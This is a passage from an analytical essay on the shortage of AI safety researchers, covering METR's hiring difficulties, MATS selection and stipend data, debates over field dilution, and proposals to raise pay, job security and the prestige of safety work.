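METR meets most of these conditions. It is well known, and its salaries are close to those at AI laboratories. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report published on 3 August, METR had 35 staff and ideally wanted many times more, but was struggling to hire even at salaries of up to $503,000. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage limited which questions they could study, especially about how AI models reason internally.

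METR's adverts fit this account. Its main research advert is dated 10 March 2026, and a job board still listed it on 12 June. METR's *Director of Operations* (2025) dates from August 2025, and the same board still listed it the following April. This evidence is only suggestive, because job boards sometimes keep old adverts. METR also used the research advert to collect applications for several kinds of post, so it may have hired some applicants while the advert stayed open.

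Elsewhere, one organisation in the interview study received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. An employer can have that many applicants and still be short of people, as a little arithmetic shows.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and five of them could do it well. The employer's test passes 90 per cent of suitable candidates and 5 per cent of unsuitable ones. On average, 4.5 suitable people and about 25 unsuitable ones pass, so someone who passes has a 15 per cent chance of being suitable. If the employer adds a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about four suitable people and one unsuitable person will pass both, and the chance rises to 77 per cent.

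The more harm a bad employee would do, the surer an employer must be that a candidate is good. Let *G* be the value a good employee adds and *L* the harm a bad one does, and suppose an empty post does no harm. Hiring someone who has a chance *p* of being good is worthwhile only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must exceed *L* / (*G* + *L*). If a bad employee does as much harm as a good one does good, *p* must exceed 50 per cent. If the harm is three times as large, *p* must exceed 75 per cent, and the employer in the example needs both tests to be that sure.

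So an employer with hundreds of applicants can reasonably insist on several stages, and may still hire nobody if the tests are worse than these. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that an empty post does no harm. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should regard six months without a head of operations as a serious loss. If the vacancy does harm *V*, the employer should hire whenever *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than −*V*, which is a lower standard than if the vacancy did no harm.

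### Too few supervisors, or too much caution

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical jobs. They mainly attributed the shortage to a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. If an organisation has four such people and each can manage three juniors, it has room for twelve juniors, however many people apply. It will therefore prefer applicants who can choose their own research problems and need little help, and these are mostly people with years of experience.

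A shortage of senior people explains this pattern better than a general shortage of talent. Fellowships and junior jobs reject many able people while senior posts stay open, because there are too few seniors to train them. The shortage is also slow to fix, since an organisation that hires only researchers who can already work independently does nothing to produce more of them. AI may be making the problem worse. The interviewees said that senior engineers get much more from AI coding tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code, and they expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

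A lack of supervisors is only one of the limits on hiring. Some of the larger organisations had room to grow but couldn't get permission for extra posts. Seven of the professionals in the interview study thought employers were too cautious, with some openly preferring an empty post to the risk of a bad appointment. They contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to fund risky projects. Rejected candidates tend to think employers should take more risks, but the April 2026 review supports them on one point. Several fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, even though a disappointing fellow leaves after a few months.

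One recruiter in the interview study regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready for the next stage. Another organisation gave work trials to people with impressive operations CVs. Several did badly, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Both experiences are consistent with employers being cautious and with a real shortage of suitable candidates, because someone who looks qualified on paper may not be.

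### How well employers choose

Employers cause part of the shortage themselves if they often reject people who would have done well. The best evidence comes from MATS (2026), which compared admitted applicants' materials with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three rounds, the materials explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the differences in ratings. MATS therefore could not see most of what makes a good fellow when it chose whom to admit.

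The coding test did especially badly. Among admitted applicants, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, even though a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. MATS's analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

That recommendation may go too far. Only people who got in received ratings, and most of them could already program well. The test might predict little within that group and still be useful for excluding applicants who can't program. The ratings are also imprecise, since mentors seem to have formed one general impression of each fellow and based every score on it.

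Employers have responded to weak evidence by relying on people they know. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a respected colleague, more than interviews, credentials or publications. They gave little weight to academic references because professors praise nearly everyone. This is sensible for each employer, but a reference from the Leeds engineer's manager of ten years may count for less than one from a safety researcher who supervised her for three months. The fellowship she couldn't afford could have given her that supervision.

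Applicants' use of AI has made written applications even less informative. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advert suspiciously well, and candidates who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Better screening would help employers identify more of the suitable applicants, but it can't help much when almost none of the suitable people apply, which seems to be the more serious problem for senior research posts.

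### Whether pay or prestige keeps the missing people away

METR's jobs attract 670 applicants, so low pay can't be keeping people away in general. But it could still deter the few people METR most wants, many of whom already work at AI companies. METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledged that it offers salaries close to those companies' but no shares.

Employers can usually fill a post if they pay enough, so "people, not money" may be a false choice. METR has continued to raise its offers. In *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) mocked a METR advert from around the beginning of September that offered $402,048 to $578,583 for someone to investigate cyberattacks. The top of that range was 15 per cent above METR's limit for research staff. METR may not be able to go much further, because American charities must be able to show that their salaries are reasonable compared with those for similar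 jobs. METR also refuses donations from frontier laboratories and their employees, who include many of the field's richest potential donors.

Even a million-dollar offer from METR might mainly attract people from Redwood Research or a government institute, which would fill METR's vacancy by opening one elsewhere. Higher pay increases the supply of senior researchers only if it draws people from capabilities work or other industries, keeps people who would have left, or persuades more juniors to stay long enough to become senior. All of these seem possible, but none would work as quickly as METR needs. Some of the right people will come on the existing terms, since Benton decided to leave Anthropic's safety team for METR and there is no sign that METR matched his shares.

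Low prestige is harder to judge as a reason jobs stay unfilled, because people who think a job is beneath them don't apply and leave no record. The mid-career essay is the best evidence that prestige matters, but it fits small, short-lived organisations much better than METR. Painter told Business Insider that more laboratory employees might join METR if governments set clear rules for AI. One bill under discussion would require large developers to submit to outside safety audits. Such a law would make METR's work both more respected and more powerful, so even a large rise in applications afterwards wouldn't show whether respect or power had attracted the applicants.

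## Whether better pay and prestige attract less committed people

If a law gave METR's audits more power and respect, METR would probably get more applicants, and some of them would want the power and respect more than they wanted to reduce the danger from AI. Many people in the field see this as a reason for caution. They fear dilution, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Better pay and prestige attract people who mainly want pay and prestige.
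- Recruiters can't reliably tell these people from committed ones.
- Once they are in, they choose problems that are easy or fashionable over ones that matter.
- As their share of the field grows, its standards fall.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. For example, if recruiters could always spot a careerist, the only harm to the field from the extra applicants would be the time spent rejecting them.

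### Where the worry comes from

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS cites an influential 2022 memo as an example of the field's aversion to growth. The memo opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd adds that frontier AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

By May 2023 the criticism was common enough for MATS to answer it publicly. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) lists three complaints about training programmes: they produced more researchers than there were jobs, they encouraged people who would end up doing capabilities work, and they brought in too many people who were naive or deferred too readily to others. The same month, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued for more teams working at once, because the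 existing teams might not have enough time and because new funders who needed technical leaders might choose worse ones if the field didn't supply them.

LessWrong users had raised this worry before the memo. They pointed out that AI safety could become prestigious either by winning respect for serious work on alignment or, often more easily, by stretching its definition to include work that is already respected, such as making self-driving cars safer. People who joined for the prestige would have a reason to stretch the definition. These users worried more about money and status in the wider world than about esteem from other safety researchers.

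### Whether low pay is a good filter

Some people will certainly come for the money, though the experiments in Zambia and Uganda had different results on how much harm that does. In 2023 MATS deliberately set its grants significantly below what its median fellow could earn from an industry internship, as a barrier, though they were still well above academic pay. It also expected applicants to know as much as someone who had taken an introductory alignment course.

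Low pay filters people by financial need as well as commitment. Suppose an internship would pay $20,000 more than the fellowship. A student whose parents cover his rent can easily turn the internship down, while a student with a child may care more about AI safety and still have to take it. Unpaid work excludes people in need even more strongly. In a 2024 survey, 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. They were presumably keen, but they must also have had some way to live for three months without an income.

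A low stipend also does little to deter careerists, because the reward they want comes later. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, argues that MATS draws the most applicants as a route into industry machine learning jobs, which are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world. Alumni who answered the MATS survey often named a stronger CV as a benefit. An ambitious graduate with savings will accept three months of modest pay for a chance at a salary from an AI lab. So although a low stipend is meant to screen out less committed people, it tends to keep out parents with mortgages and still admit careerists with money.

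MATS has since become more generous. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, and the stipend for January 2027 is higher still. One former fellow suggested that MATS's website could state that AI might kill everyone, a filter that wouldn't disadvantage poor applicants. Such a statement might put off people who only want a line on their CV, though it would also put off good researchers who take the risks seriously but don't expect extinction.

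### Telling committed applicants from ambitious ones

MATS tries to find out whether people are applying "for the right reasons", as its *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* puts it. In summer 2026 it asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. It also asked which courses and organisations they had been involved with, and for how long. MATS's analysts recommend keeping the ranking score as a quick screen without trusting it blindly. That may still overrate the score, since an ambitious applicant can learn the expected order in a weekend, and a committed applicant who has thought hard and disagrees with it will lose marks.

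Mentors know the fellows much better, and they rate "mission alignment" as well as skill. But MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that the two ratings rise and fall together, probably because mentors tend to score each fellow from one general impression. We therefore can't use the ratings to distinguish commitment from ability.

Even ability is hard to judge early on. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher rates 60 junior people, all already motivated by AI safety, on how promising they seemed at a first meeting and how promising they seem now. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people the researcher now rates highest had first seemed "somewhat above average"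 and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, so they may have been even less accurate than these figures suggest.

In the same essay, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that technology companies rejected her internship applications without an interview and that an AI laboratory once discussed firing her. When she hired people herself, she often felt very uncertain about candidates, even after long work trials. If recruiters make mistakes like these about ability, which shows in someone's work, they will probably make more about motives, which people can fake.

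Screening mistakes may badly harm a programme with a fixed number of places. Suppose a fellowship has 60 places and 200 applicants, half of them committed. Its screening passes 80 per cent of committed applicants and 40 per cent of the others. It then fills the places at random from those who pass, which is plausible because MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calls fine ranking of the top fifth "largely guesswork". On average, 80 committed and 40 uncommitted applicants pass, so 40 of the 60 fellows are committed.

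Now a higher stipend attracts 300 more applicants, of whom 60 are committed. 128 committed and 136 uncommitted people pass, and only 29 of the fellows are committed, so the fellowship admits fewer committed people even though more apply. It would need 83 places to admit as many as before. In the earlier example of six candidates, higher pay never reduced the number of strongly motivated people who entered, because there was a job for everyone willing to take one.

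Kidd says he doesn't really understand the concern about dilution. In his view, grantmakers and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and forums can moderate weak posts. He also doubts that growth must lower average quality, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if average quality fell, he would expect a larger field to achieve more in total. The example above supports him only if the number of places grows along with applications, or if the newcomers are so much more able that they make up for caring less.

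Habryka answers that rejected people who think they deserve a place will learn what evaluators look for and imitate it, which makes every signal less informative. At worst, organised groups will try to damage the field's judgement to get in. He compares this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, but said it might come with time. Recruiters now see CVs that match the advert suspiciously well, a mild form of the imitation Habryka describes.

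Another field-builder in the discussion pointed out that investment banks and trading firms attract many people who want money and still seem to hire well. But he conceded that AI safety employers often find it harder than those firms do to tell whether someone is working on what matters or just looking good.

### Whether results can replace motives

If other people could judge safety research by its results, the researcher's motives would hardly matter. For example, finding a real flaw in a monitoring system is useful even if a careerist finds it. One LessWrong user argued that alignment research is unusually easy to evaluate, easier than a contractor's work on a house.

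Reviewers can catch a bad safety experiment more easily than an unimportant one. For example, anyone with access to the right models can check whether a method for detecting deception works on a model trained to deceive, but it is much harder to check whether the method will still matter for systems far more capable than today's. Safety researchers don't even agree on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, has made the world safer, though companies have used it for years.

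The history of mainstream AI raises a similar difficulty for the dilution argument. During the 2010s AI became one of the most prestigious and best-paid fields in science. Progress sped up even though the field attracted plenty of people who wanted status and startups that were mostly hype, so an influx of careerists doesn't have to ruin a field. But ambitious people in capabilities work can mostly get ahead by doing what their employer wants, because a more capable model brings its makers money and fame. A safety researcher can become well known for a paper that makes nobody safer. The comparison is therefore most reassuring for safety teams with a clear target, such as blocking a known attack, and least reassuring for research on problems that haven't appeared yet.

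Critics say MATS has already drifted towards easy problems. One claimed it had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real difficulties of alignment. Kidd answered that this referred to two people, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision. The critic admitted he didn't know the details, but still thought Kidd was responsible for choosing research better than the field as a whole does, and didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse.

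A MATS mentor who toured the fellows' posters also found most of the projects shallow, though he acknowledged that three months is short for deep work. He attributed this to career incentives rather than a lack of commitment. Fellows' careers benefit most from projects that other people can quickly recognise as achievements, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. During his own internship in 2017, he mostly thought about AI safety for three months and wrote a few blog posts. For his latest round, he chose people who seemed content to do the same.

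The need to find another job explains quick, fashionable papers more convincingly than people's motives do, because it affects everyone whose job is ending. A deeply committed fellow whose funding ends in August has nearly as much reason to write such a paper as a careerist does. If this explanation is right, a more secure income would improve the choice of problems, regardless of how it changed the mix of applicants.

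### How quickly newcomers can learn

Standards could fall even if every newcomer were sincere. One of Kidd's readers mentioned "Eternal September", a phrase from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New students used to arrive each September and learn its customs, but in 1993 commercial providers began sending newcomers all year round, too many to teach. The reader argued that a field that grows too fast likewise can't pass on what it knows. Weak recruits in local groups would also leave promising beginners with fewer good people to learn from.

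If a field grows by a factor of *g* each year and nobody leaves, the share of people with less than a year's experience is 1 − 1/*g*.

| Growth | *g* | Share with under a year's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd's figure for researchers entering the field | 1.25 | 20% |
| Tenfold in eight years | 1.33 | 25% |
| A hundredfold in eight years | 1.78 | 44% |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 50% |

Kidd's lower target, tenfold growth, would barely change the share of beginners, so it seems unlikely to overwhelm anyone's ability to teach. The higher target would make nearly half the field new at any time, so Habryka's fears look much more reasonable in that case. Frontier laboratories have grown that fast, but they have managers, training budgets and customers to keep newcomers in line.

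### Whether MATS fellows have got worse

MATS is a good test of the argument because entry has become much more competitive. According to Kidd, it accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but 27 per cent for winter 2026.

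In the comments on his 2025 essay, Kidd wrote that MATS's standard had risen with every round for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the median fellow had obviously been getting worse for several rounds. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. He thought recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but were worse contributors to the field.

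Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, scores on a coding test and the jobs fellows later got had consistently improved. He thought Habryka's "half" was wrong. But he agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about skill in running experiments, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug". MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had taken much interest.

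Kidd was judging research skill, while Habryka was judging how well fellows understood the danger and how concerned they were about it. Both could be right, because a fellow can be excellent at running experiments and have little idea which ones are worth running.

Neither had strong evidence, however. The falling acceptance rate doesn't help Kidd, because, as Habryka pointed out, it would also fall if more careerists applied. The coding test doesn't help him much either, since its scores barely predicted how mentors rated the fellows. For the mentors' ratings, MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives these figures:

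| MATS round | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Round 8 was the latest that Kidd could have known about, and its average was slightly below the previous two. The ratings had neither risen consistently nor declined steadily across these rounds. Round 9 was rated highest of the four, but MATS used different instruments to measure its rounds, and the mentors changed too. Habryka suspected that ratings would rise whenever MATS recruited mentors who wanted machine learning skill and then found them fellows who had it. Kidd thought this was basically correct.

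Habryka relied on his own impressions. A fellow who had attended rounds 4 and 8 gave them some support, guessing that quality had gone down slightly. The fellow had met some people in round 8 who seemed never to have thought much about extinction, but said most were very concerned about it and that round 4 had included more very incompetent people.

Even if Habryka is right about the decline, pay and prestige may not be the cause. Another reader suggested that the early rounds took people who had cared about AI safety for years, so later rounds had to recruit people newer to the subject. Kidd's explanation was that MATS had moved from theoretical research to experiments. Either change could produce fellows who know less about strategy, even if none of them were careerists.

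MATS could settle much of this fairly cheaply. The fellow who attended twice proposed a test without internet access, with questions such as why training by trial and error might produce a system that seeks power. Asking the same questions in every round would show whether understanding had fallen. Breaking ratings down by mentor, which Habryka wondered about, would show whether the same mentor rates recent fellows more highly than earlier ones. A panel that both men trusted could compare fellows' contributions by judging research from different rounds with the names removed, although the AI models in a paper would often reveal its date. None of this would show whether rewards were responsible for any change. To test that, MATS would have to vary the stipend or the advert at random, as Zambia's health ministry did with its posters.

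### Recruits who move into capabilities work

A recruit who leaves for capabilities work poses a different problem from one who does mediocre safety research, because the field may have trained someone to speed up the technology that safety researchers worry about. People who value the mission less will leave for a smaller raise. At a salary of $200,000, someone who values the mission at $50,000 a year would leave for any offer above $250,000, while someone who values it at $450,000 would stay until the offer passed $650,000.

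The best-known cautionary tale comes from the AIRCS workshops, which introduced computer scientists to the risks of AI. A recruiter who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety nonprofit, at these workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the participant whose mind he most obviously changed had seemed uninterested at first but decided by the end to work on AI safety. A few months later the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it when the recruiter told the story in 2025. The recruiter calls this "paradoxical impact". He still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but warns that after a few conversations a recruiter has little idea what people will do, and that those easiest to persuade may also be the most easily confused.

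Figures for MATS suggest that few of its alumni go on to work on capabilities. Richards reports a 2024 survey in which 78 per cent of 72 alumni were working on alignment and one person (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, and those working on capabilities may have been less willing to say so. *MATS alumni impact analysis* adds two more people working on capabilities, who answered too late to be included in the statistics. Of the three, two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, one of whom also did alignment work, and the third was at an incubator for startups meant to improve safety.

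Other estimates are higher, partly because they count different jobs:

- In 2025 Kidd put the share of alumni doing capabilities work at frontier laboratories at about 2 per cent.
- A quick count of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships found about 4.5 per cent at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams, though not all of them necessarily do capabilities work.
- A comment from MATS gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. If 80 per cent work in safety, that makes 10 per cent in capabilities, presumably at companies of all kinds.

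Whether losing 2 or 10 per cent to capabilities work is serious depends on how much harm each of those people does. In 2023 MATS guessed that one more typical fellow in safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". That may be true of the typical researcher, but someone who joins Anthropic's pretraining team is not typical. If eight people went into safety for every one who went into capabilities, the programme would do more harm than good only if each capabilities recruit did over eight times as much harm as each safety recruit did good. If 80 per cent went into safety and 2 per cent into capabilities, the threshold would be forty times. People who think safety work at the laboratories also speeds up AI would set the losses much higher, since by Kidd's figures another 22 per cent of alumni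 do safety work at for-profit companies.

These ratios also count careers that might have gone the same way without MATS. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have ended up in AI anyway, since the median fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. If so, MATS isn't fully responsible for either the few who went into capabilities or the many who went into safety. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better idea of the programme's effect, but an evaluator who examined 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found none that had published such a comparison.

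A pay rise at safety organisations would affect these departures in two ways. It would attract more people who care little about the mission, who are the most easily tempted away. But if salaries rose by $100,000, a capabilities team would also have to offer $100,000 more to hire anyone already there.

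## Proposals to raise pay, security and standing

Funders and employers have tried to make AI safety work more attractive by raising salaries, lengthening grants, paying people to retrain and seeking more respect for the field. The argument's fourth premise is that changes like these would improve the field. Each can only help with a particular obstacle. A higher salary may attract an engineer with a mortgage, but it doesn't help a doctoral student whose supervisor thinks the subject is a waste of time.

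### Higher salaries at nonprofits

METR has gone a long way towards matching its candidates' outside offers, and it still has trouble hiring. It had 35 staff in August 2026, so another $100,000 a year for each would cost $3.5 million. Closing the gap with a laboratory researcher who earns a million dollars would take about $500,000 each, or $17.5 million. The field's largest funder could afford either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to the field in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. (Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder.)

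The legal limit on charity salaries may not be much of a barrier. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* treats it as extra paperwork, since the Gates Foundation sometimes pays people millions.

The main objection to raising pay is that existing staff get the raise too. Suppose a nonprofit pays 100 people $300,000 each and raises salaries by 10 per cent. If its staff grows by 20 per cent, as the Mexican recruitment drive would suggest, it pays an extra $3 million to existing staff and $6.6 million to 20 newcomers, a total of $480,000 per newcomer. If its staff grows by only 2 per cent, the most that researchers found at American veterans' hospitals, the total is $1.83 million per newcomer.

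Raising pay to recruit more staff costs *w*(1 + *r* + 1/*e*) per extra worker, where *w* is the old salary, *r* is the raise as a fraction of it, and *e* is the percentage growth in staff for each 1 per cent added to pay. The cost depends mostly on *e*, which nobody knows for AI safety.

### Longer grants, and grants for changing careers

Many people outside the big employers live on grants of a year or less. One alumnus quoted in *MATS alumni impact analysis* had applied for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to keep relying on. For experienced people, who want at least two years of funding, the mid-career essay recommends copying focused research organisations. These each work on a single technical problem, with up to five years of secured funding and early reviews to catch failures.

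Coefficient Giving has made at least one grant on this scale. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the funder gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. That would pay for 20 people for three years, even if each cost $600,000 a year, including computing.

Funders like short grants because they can back more projects and drop the failures. With $12 million, a funder can support twelve projects at $1 million for one year, or four projects at $1 million a year for three years. Reviewing the three-year projects after twelve months restores some flexibility, because the funder can end the weak ones early. If a third fail the review, the average cost per project falls to $2.33 million and the money covers about five. But staff then have a one-in-three chance of losing their jobs after a year, which brings back much of the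 insecurity.

Career-transition grants pay people's living costs while they retrain. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list of funders, includes a fund that gives individuals, independent researchers and new projects $5,000 to $200,000. The Leeds engineer's family might need $72,000 for a year. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022 on a career-transition grant, paused his doctorate, went through MATS and founded Apollo Research. There seem to be no figures on how many recipients find a job, and a grant for a year's search doesn't create a job at the end of it.

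A supporter of field-building has suggested insurance for people who leave a secure job to start something. If the project failed and they couldn't find decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years. The funder would pay at most $300,000 per person, or $20,000 for someone who found work after four months. The supporter assumes that capable people can nearly always return to their old kind of job. If so, the insurance would be cheap and would mainly reassure people.

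### What fellowships pay

Stipends help people who lack the savings to train unpaid. Most of the rates in the table below come from Larkin's November 2026 map of programmes. For MATS, the table uses the rate announced for January, because Larkin's figure of $1,250 a week was the summer 2026 rate.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Equivalent for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £60,000 |
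| MATS, from January 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $76,800 |
| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $100,800 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $200,200 |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Annual salary | $155,000–$285,000 |

The MATS stipend, which comes with free housing, rose only from $4,800 a month in summer 2023 to $5,000 for autumn 2026.

The MATS Residency comes closest to what experienced people ask for. It pays a real salary for up to two years, plus up to $25,000 for moving costs. But it takes at most 30 people a year, and at $220,000 each, their salaries would total $6.6 million a year.

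Anthropic's fellowship pays about 2.6 times the MATS rate, and Larkin cites an estimate that it accepted about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Some of the money goes to training people outside safety research. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the programme now has five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning.

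### Shares and charitable bonuses

The mid-career essay also suggests founding public benefit companies, which pursue a social purpose as well as profit and can give their staff shares. Anthropic is one, and its shares have made many of its safety staff rich. Few other safety companies are likely to do the same. If a startup worth $20 million gave an engineer 1 per cent of its shares over four years, she would gain $50,000 a year on paper. A company that sells safety tests would also have a commercial reason to please the laboratories that buy them, as would any of its evaluators who owned shares.

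Another suggestion is a bonus that each employee directs to a charity of her choice. Someone who would have given away $30,000 anyway should value a $30,000 bonus almost as much as salary. Someone who wouldn't have given anything gains little, so people who worry about dilution should object to the bonus less than to a raise. It wouldn't help an engineer pay her mortgage, though, and no safety nonprofit seems to have reported trying it.

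Anthropic already does something similar on a much larger scale. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half of Anthropic's staff have joined a scheme for pledging shares to charity. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million therefore produces $4 million for charity. To hire her, a nonprofit has to persuade her that her work there would do more good than that money.

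### Peter Park's plan to make safety more prestigious

In 2022 Peter Park, a behavioural scientist then at Harvard, proposed making safety work more prestigious than capabilities work. He compared safety research to green energy and capabilities research to burning fossil fuels, because companies and countries race ahead while everyone bears the risk. Jobs at oil companies pay well but carry little prestige. Park thought capabilities work might end up the same way, so that safety could attract recruits without matching the pay of very rich companies.

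He wanted to offer capabilities researchers fellowships, retreats and conferences with eminent guests, and to talk to them one at a time. Those who moved into safety would mentor newcomers, who would mentor others in turn. He aimed to recruit all capabilities researchers until somebody had solved alignment.

A reader Park had asked for advice urged him not to go ahead. More than 10,000 people had attended one machine learning conference in 2019, and the whole field, including engineers, had hundreds of thousands of people, so talking to each of them would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without changing their minds. Researchers also had money, status and enjoyable work to lose, and safety organisations couldn't have hired them all. An organised campaign of private persuasion might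 also seem weird or unethical to them, and talk of AI's enormous power might encourage reckless people to build it.

The critic also questioned whether moving people out of capabilities work was the right goal. Suppose progress in each field depends on the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that every doubling brings the same gain. One more person in a field of *n* people then adds about 1/*n*. With 1,000 people in safety and 100,000 in capabilities, a researcher who switches adds about 1/1,000 to safety progress and subtracts about 1/100,000 from capabilities progress. Nearly all the benefit comes from her safety work, so the field should recruit whoever is easiest to recruit, such as students who already care about the problem.

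A collaborator of Park's replied that fewer than 1,000 people were really advancing general AI. If so, each departure would slow capabilities about a hundred times as much as in the example. The critic agreed that a smaller group would be easier to persuade, but still doubted that better arguments would overcome the incentives. It might be better to wait for something that made researchers more receptive, such as an accident or a warning from someone eminent.

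The fossil-fuel comparison is also weak because many safety researchers work for the companies that Park wanted to make less prestigious. A stigma would fall on them too, and might drive out the most conscientious first. Oil companies can still hire engineers, because they pay them enough to put up with the disapproval.

Nobody seems to have carried out the whole plan. Its more modest parts, such as better courses and events where AI researchers could meet people worried about risk, already existed in 2022, and the critic supported them.

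### Prizes, professorships and famous names

Prizes can bring recognition to people without credentials. In autumn 2026, for example, the Alignment Research Center was running a public contest called the White-Box Estimation Challenge. But prizes are a poor substitute for a salary. If 50 equally able people each spend a month competing for $100,000, they earn an average of $2,000, so contests mostly suit people who already have an income.

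One suggestion for raising the field's standing in universities was to "invest in making more Stuart Russells". Supporters would help promising researchers get scholarships, conference invitations, co-authors and teaching posts. This addresses the academic obstacle directly, since hiring committees look for these things. But funding a professorship does not guarantee that the rest of the department will respect it. The approach is also slow, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 is unlikely to have a permanent post before the 2030s. Money for students and computing at universities that already employ safety researchers would bring results sooner.

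Endorsements from eminent scientists cost almost nothing. When Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, it became much harder to dismiss the worry as ignorant. But the signatures probably followed a change of opinion as well as causing one, since nearly all of the rise in support for more safety research in AI Impacts' surveys came before 2023.

### Recognition for founders and support staff

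MATS added a founding and field-building track to its autumn 2026 programme, with the same stipend and housing as researchers get. GovAI has an "applied" track in London for people who work in communications, policy, operations and programme management. These tracks give organisers a recognised credential and a visible route to a job, which student organisers have lacked.

The first MATS founders finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know what they will achieve. The test will be whether their organisations do useful work, because the field could easily produce more founders without getting more good organisations.

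### What alumni figures can show

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80 per cent of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety startups. Successful alumni were more likely to answer MATS's 2025 survey, and MATS's own analysis describes the results as an upper bound. The analysis also puts 94 per cent of one group of 18 alumni at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at frontier laboratories, so either the categories overlap or the coding has errors.

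Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much difference MATS made. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 later work in AI safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship brought in 20. If employers could have filled 15 of those 20 jobs with equally good people, the field gained only five people.

The second problem may well be real, since alumni often said MATS had given them a stronger CV or useful connections. Unlike better skills, which add to what the field can do, a stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job ahead of another.

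Asking alumni what would have happened without MATS is not much help. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, but "possibly" is a very weak claim.

Thomas-Walters (2026) found in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that none of 17 training programmes had published a comparison group. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. At least $70 million had gone into AI safety training, but only two of the programmes gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot had raised $35 million and reported that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

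Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but had not published the results. Unpublished investigations may help Coefficient decide what to fund, but nobody else can check or learn from them.

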